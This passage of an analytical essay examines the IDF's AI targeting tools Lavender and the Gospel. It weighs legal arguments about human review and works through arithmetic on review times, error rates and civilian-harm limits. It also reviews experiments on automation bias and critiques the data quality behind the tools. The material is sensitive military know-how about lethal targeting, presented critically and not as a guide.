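Mimran and Dahan answered Bo and Dorsey directly by pointing to the review in the target room. That reply depends on whether every file reaches the reviewers and on what they can see. Lawyers are well placed to correct a mistake about which groups are lawful targets or a bad judgment about proportionality, but they need evidence from outside the original file to correct a mistake in classification or location.

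Suppose that Lavender wrongly marks 100 civilians and an analyst catches half of them. If a second reviewer consults fresh sources and catches half of the rest, 25 would still be wrongly marked. If the reviewer instead reads the same summary as the analyst, nearly all of the remaining 50 may stay marked, because whatever misled the analyst will probably mislead the reviewer too.

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) found it implausible that the lawyers had enough time to review targets diligently. The Israeli Air Force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran had accepted an estimate that at most about 50 lawyers served Southern Command in rotation, and Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were free to work on targets at any one time.

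His own figures are more favorable to the IDF than he suggests. If one lawyer reviewed each file, there would have been almost 17 minutes per target. That could be enough to weigh civilian harm using a well-prepared file, especially for a launch site the military already knew about. It is too little to establish someone's identity from scratch, and the lawyers would have spent some of that time on files they rejected.

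Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment under Elliott's article that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target file and, in large-scale combat, cannot always provide one. He had taken part in thousands of such reviews and had sometimes averted strikes that would have killed civilians. He may well be right about what armies can manage, but his defence of the pace of targeting weakens Mimran and Dahan's case for the process, because legal advisers cannot correct files they do not receive.

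The two men also disagreed about how separate the reviewers should be. Elliott wanted a firewall between the intelligence staff who develop targets and the operations staff who strike them, and was alarmed that Mimran and Dahan described Fire Factory as combining the two phases. Cox replied that these staffs work closely together for good reason and that separating them would increase the risk to civilians. Close cooperation probably does help people share what they know, but it also makes them more likely to make the same mistake.

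A case from another war shows how a mistake can survive several stages of targeting. On 28 February 2026, United States forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) draw on press reports and a former intelligence analyst's testimony that staff knew the targeting database was out of date. Years earlier, someone had reportedly questioned its entry for the school. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI-enabled systems very quickly turned old intelligence into operational decisions, and that people approved the output without questioning the intelligence behind it. They do not claim that AI created the error.

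The evidence about Minab is incomplete, since the US Defense Department had published no official account by July. An outdated record is also a different problem from a machine's wrong guess about a person, so Minab proves nothing about Israeli targeting. It does count against Schmitt's hope that such systems protect against stale data, because software can only refresh a record that somebody has updated. Mimran and Dahan's confidence in later review also seems too general in light of Minab. More reviewers help when they look at different evidence, and neither writer shows that the IDF's reviewers did.

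### The argument that lawful attacks can be too many

Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin published *Algorithms of War* with the Lieber Institute in January 2024, nine days before *Beyond the Headlines* appeared in the same symposium. They argued that the deaths and destruction in Gaza created a strong "prima facie claim" that Israel's AI tools were not calibrated to minimise civilian harm. They also doubted that commanders could challenge statistical correlations they only partly understood, and called for more transparency. The inference from the death toll is shaky, because commanders who accept more civilian deaths will cause more of them even with perfectly calibrated software.

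Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa avoids this difficulty because his argument holds even if every attack is lawful. He developed it with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University, who has also written with Mimran, and summarises it in Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. IHL does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything the law allowed. Software that supplies far more targets removes much of that last limit.

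In his illustration, people working without such software find 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. At the slower rate, an army would need 370 years to get through a list of 37,000 names, Lavender's reported peak, so it would have to choose whom to attack. At the faster rate, it would need about two years. His figures are only illustrative, but Kochavi's figures for the IDF describe an increase four times as large.

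Proportionality does not cap total civilian deaths, because commanders apply it to one attack at a time. Suppose each strike kills two civilians, and two deaths are never excessive for the target. The slower army would kill 200 civilians in a year and the faster one 36,500, and neither would break the rule. Shereshevsky worries most about wars between bitter enemies, where moral and practical reasons for holding back are already weak.

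Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz had made a moral version of this argument about the Gospel in *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (Opinio Juris, 2023). They argued that keeping people in the process offers little reassurance if those people accept an overly broad idea of who may be killed. Shereshevsky makes the argument harder to dismiss by granting that the operators act lawfully and in good faith.

Mimran's recollection that the IDF turned to weaker intelligence once its best targets ran out is a good reply to the argument that scarcity produces restraint. If he is right, scarcity did not always have that effect, and a larger supply could replace bad targets with better ones. But the IDF's own figures show that the number of attacks rose steeply, which makes this less reassuring. It is unclear how much of the rise the software caused. Shereshevsky leaves open whether states in such a war would attack just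 as widely without these systems, up to the limit of what people could manage. The IDF could have bombed high-rises without them.

Shany and Shereshevsky considered several remedies, including a tighter proportionality rule for AI-assisted strikes. The law could presume such a strike illegal once civilian harm passed a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Under a threshold of five civilian deaths, the strike on the junior fighter in the block of flats, with twelve civilians around him, would be presumed illegal. If only high-value targets were allowed, he could not be the target of an AI-assisted strike at all.

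Shereshevsky names two difficulties. States would have to agree on what a high-value target is, and a defender might respond by placing even more fighters and equipment among civilians. Another problem is that a military could deny that software had assisted a strike if an analyst also found the target by hand. A military can also come to treat a fixed limit as permission to kill up to that number, as Abraham's sources say happened in Gaza. And a limit for each strike does not limit the total. With a limit of five per strike, 50 strikes a day could still kill 250 people. Restricting the strikes to high-value targets would address the scale more directly, though states that want these systems for their speed have little reason to accept it.

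### What remains in dispute

These lawyers agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. None of them thinks that being listed by Lavender is enough to justify an attack on someone, and even the harshest critics accept that a human approved the targets.

They disagree about what Lavender gives that person. Schmitt describes it as a collection of records, while Bo and Dorsey describe it as a nomination. Elliott suggests both could be right, because a tool designed to help analysts search may have become a way to validate targets in the first weeks of the war. In that case, the software's design would do little to settle the disagreement, and investigators would need to know what officers saw on their screens in October 2023 and what they were ordered to do with it.

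Whether later checks are independent is also a factual question. The IDF could largely answer it by showing which sources the second reviewer opened and how often that person overturned the first reviewer's decision.

Records cannot show whether scale is itself a legal problem. Under the present rules it mostly is not, unless speed prevents proper verification or leads to excessive harm in a particular attack. Shereshevsky is asking states to change those rules, and better technology would make that request more urgent. A system that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would meet much of Bo and Dorsey's objection, but it would also let an army identify more people it could lawfully kill.

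## Evidence on human checking and civilian harm

Much of the legal argument depends on what officers did with the names and buildings the software gave them. The best-known numbers come from Abraham's report on Lavender, and simple arithmetic shows which conclusions they support.

### What the Lavender figures add up to

Spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list at its peak would have taken officers about 206 hours. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, about 300 soldiers staffed the IDF's "target factory" around the clock early in the war. Divided among 300 people, the 206 hours would come to about 41 minutes each.

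The soldiers could have checked each name for much longer. At an hour per name, 300 soldiers working eight hours a day would have finished the list in a little over two weeks if they had done nothing else. They had other work, including suggestions from the Gospel, and some were probably not analysts. Even so, it is hard to argue that the list was too long for them to spend more than 20 seconds on a name.

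The 206 hours and the 3,700 people wrongly marked at a 10% error rate don't measure strikes or deaths. The military may never have found some people on the list, and commanders may have refused some strikes because too many civilians were nearby. The 3,700 also excludes relatives and neighbours who died beside someone Lavender had marked correctly. These deaths may well outnumber those caused by mistaken identity.

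If the IDF had killed everyone on the list, and 15 civilians with each of them, almost 600,000 people would have died. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 45,000 deaths by December 2024. So either the IDF never struck most of the people on the list, or most strikes killed far fewer civilians than the reported limit allowed, and probably both are true.

### What insiders told the Washington Post

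The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymously, and their accounts support parts of both stories. Three said that analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources. Five said that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it before it entered the target bank. This is good evidence that something like Mimran's target room existed. According to the Post, vetting a suggestion from the Gospel or Lavender during the war took between three minutes and five hours, so even the shortest check was nine times as long as the reported 20 seconds.

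Two people said that at the start of the war the military cut the human-derived intelligence it required to corroborate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza Division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another source said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This source thought it acceptable to halve the work in a war, but objected that officers then "sometimes cut all the work".

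In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Post's investigation for their view that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". The investigation's range of three minutes to five hours per check partly supports this view, but it also describes strikes with no corroboration. The testimony fits better with checking that varied between units and from week to week. Some of the Post's sources may also have spoken to Abraham, so the two reports are not necessarily independent.

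According to the investigation, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official was not sure that even the person preparing the report knew. A commander who doesn't know that software produced a finding can't give it the extra scrutiny that may be needed to catch a mistake.

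### Experiments on trust in the machine

Critics of the IDF often assume that officers defer to software because of automation bias, which Mimran and his co-authors also warned about. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested this assumption on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare*, published online by the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026. They built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments in which participants decided whether to approve strikes.

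Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. This is algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a machine's output less than the same advice from a person. More detail about the basis for a recommendation reduced the aversion, and Shereshevsky writes that it eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though he calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

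The result is some evidence against the view that people naturally defer to machines. It doesn't show that the participants were good at catching errors, because it only compares two sources of advice. For example, participants who approved 80% of strikes when the information came from a person and 70% when it came from the system would be averse to the algorithm but would still approve most of what it proposed. Explanations that make people readier to approve strikes are an improvement only if the recommendations are sound.

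Aversion to software protects civilians when the software proposes an attack, but it can get them killed when the software warns against one. Kahn and her co-authors give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected its output.

Their own experiment measured errors directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, cadets received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with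 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

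The middle row is the most useful because it covers only the rounds with wrong advice, where people could be misled. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled, but wrong advice still changed their answers about one time in twelve.

Kahn and colleagues describe the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. This is doubtful because the cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice. The 44.4% therefore seems to include many cadets who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right. The researchers concede that people may also have kept their answers because they were confident in them, rather than because they distrusted the AI.

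Neither experiment comes close to the conditions that Abraham's sources describe. The cadets had even less time per decision than the officer who spoke of 20 seconds, but he made dozens of such decisions a day in a war, while they made ten in a survey that typically took 12 minutes, for a small bonus on their course grade. The Israeli experiment had more suitable participants and a more realistic screen, but it was still a survey using simulated scenarios, and no superiors were demanding more targets. A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they were under scrutiny.

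Kahn and her co-authors acknowledge that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which would be an organisational failure rather than operator bias. Abraham's sources allege something similar. An officer can distrust Lavender and still approve its suggestions because the army has told him to. The experiments therefore weaken operator bias as an explanation for hasty approvals, but they can't show whether such approvals took place.

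The West Point results suggest why sensible people might check less. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or machine, had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). It is reasonable to trust a well-tested adviser more, but the army's reported check of Lavender's names may have given its officers a similar reason to review them less carefully.

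### The quality of the data

In September 2024 Human Rights Watch published an assessment of four digital tools: Lavender, the Gospel, Where's Daddy? and a system that monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza. It concluded that all four use faulty data and inexact approximations. It also confirmed that the IDF uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does. But it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or to what extent officers combined them with other intelligence. Human Rights Watch identified ways the tools could lead to mistakes, but its findings do not show how often mistakes happened.

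The evacuation system tracked more than a million mobile phones and coloured a map of 620 blocks according to how many residents had left. Phone masts give only an approximate location, and many phones had no power because Israel had cut off electricity. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of an IDF website. Its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the IDF used the data for.

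An intelligence officer told the Post how his unit used such estimates in a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The unit counted the phones connected to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that figure by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander. The formula did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

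A figure of 25% would suggest that three of the twelve residents in the block of flats were at home. But a district average is a poor guide to one building, and all twelve might have stayed. A commander could then conscientiously weigh three expected deaths and approve a strike that killed twelve. In mid-2024, RUSI published the view that Israeli intelligence was sophisticated enough to leave no reason to doubt the IDF's estimates of civilian harm. The officer's account is a reason to doubt some of them, though he was describing one campaign and the military also used drone footage to count people.

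Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender uses "positive unlabeled learning", or that it shares technology with the tool in the colonel's 2023 lecture. This technique trains an algorithm on people whom the military already considers militants and a much larger group whose status it has not confirmed. Mistakes in the first group, such as the ministry employees reportedly included in Lavender's training data, therefore carry over into the results. This is a better objection than Human Rights Watch's claim that the technique relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork", which seems too strong because people can check a sample of the results by hand, as the army reportedly did.

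People within the IDF worried about the systems' accuracy. Two former senior military leaders told the Post that an internal audit had found that some Arabic-processing systems misinterpreted key slang words and phrases. Hamas operatives often used "batikh", the word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. An audit of one language tool found it less accurate than a human officer would have been.

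Meanwhile Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists, so it had fewer people who could recognise such mistakes. By October 2023 about 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice as many as a decade earlier. Some of the critics may have lost out in this reorganisation, which also removed leaders thought to resist AI. But the audits are more specific than the usual complaints about new management. The Post does not date the audits, so the military may have corrected some of the faults before the war.

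The IDF told the Post that compiling information effectively makes the process more accurate, and that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Mimran called the technology a game-changer for pace, but when he asked himself whether it was one for quality, he answered, "I don't think so." A few months earlier he had told AFCEA that the Gospel's 200th target was essentially as good as its first. The two remarks are compatible if the quality of targets stays consistent with the software but is no better than it was before.

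### Civilian deaths and the rules for strikes

Mimran also told the Post that in 2014 the IDF accepted one civilian death for one high-level militant. For the war that began in 2023, Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, and the New York Times reported 20.

Comparing Mimran's limit of one civilian with the later limit of 15 understates the alleged change, because the militants differ in rank. The better comparison is with the alleged limit of more than 100 that RUSI cites for a senior commander. All of these figures are upper limits, and the average strike may have killed far fewer civilians. Mimran's figure is one man's recollection, and the later ones may come from overlapping groups of soldiers. The IDF says its assessments of civilian harm follow the law of armed conflict.

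The number of civilian deaths is also in dispute. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* says that, according to Israeli military data, 83% of the Palestinians Israeli forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. The figure comes from August 2025 reporting by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call on an Israeli intelligence database. The database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. The IDF told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not specify which ones.

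The calculation counts everyone outside the database as a civilian, including fighters whom Israeli intelligence never identified by name, which makes the civilian share too high. Bodies still under the rubble are missing from the total, which could make the share too low. Even a perfect figure would cover deaths from every cause, including artillery and ground fighting, and could not show which deaths followed a suggestion from software.

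Faster targeting and looser limits also multiply each other's effects. For example, if an army makes 100 strikes a day and kills one civilian in each, it kills 100 civilians a day. Making four times as many strikes would raise that to 400, accepting five deaths in each strike would raise it to 500, and doing both would raise it to 2,000. Of the 1,900 additional deaths, the extra strikes alone account for 300 and the looser limit alone for 400, while the remaining 1,200 need both. The share of additional deaths attributed to AI therefore depends on how those 1,200 are divided.

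In Gaza the two changes may have been linked. Some of the Post's sources argued that automation made the looser limits possible, because it quickly identified large numbers of low-level militants to attack. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, so the software played more than a marginal role. But the military already had such tools in 2021, when an 11-day operation killed far fewer people per day. This suggests the orders mattered more than the software, although the two wars had different aims and the tools may have improved in between.

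High civilian losses do not by themselves refute the IDF's claim that its tools reduced harm, since more people might have died without them. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* asks why the harm remains so high if the systems are more precise. Part of the answer is that a precise bomb, as the RUSI article explains, is one that hits the point it was aimed at. A 900-kilogram bomb can do that and still kill people far from the target, and better software won't prevent those deaths if the commander has already accepted them.

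The most useful evidence would compare strikes on targets that software suggested with strikes on targets that people found unaided, under the same limits. The IDF has published no such comparison. It may not have the data for junior militants, because Abraham's sources said the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on them. If so, the military often did not find out whether it had killed the right man, and even its internal files could not fully show how the two kinds of strikes compare.

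### The 2026 war with Iran

The IDF has spoken more openly about AI in its 2026 campaign against Iran, which it calls Operation Roaring Lion. In Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior military official described systems that help the air force plan and coordinate strikes in Iran and Lebanon, and one that locates missile launchers immediately after they fire. He said the army had also begun to use AI agents, which carry out complex tasks independently alongside human operators, but did not name the systems. He said strikes of this pace, scope and precision would have been impossible without such tools. According to Rudaw, Israel says it struck more than 4,000 targets in Iran before the ceasefire of 8 April, or about 100 a day. Success against launchers, which are quick to verify, would be little evidence of Lavender's reliability. The official gave no figures for how often people rejected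 the systems' suggestions or how many civilians died in the strikes.
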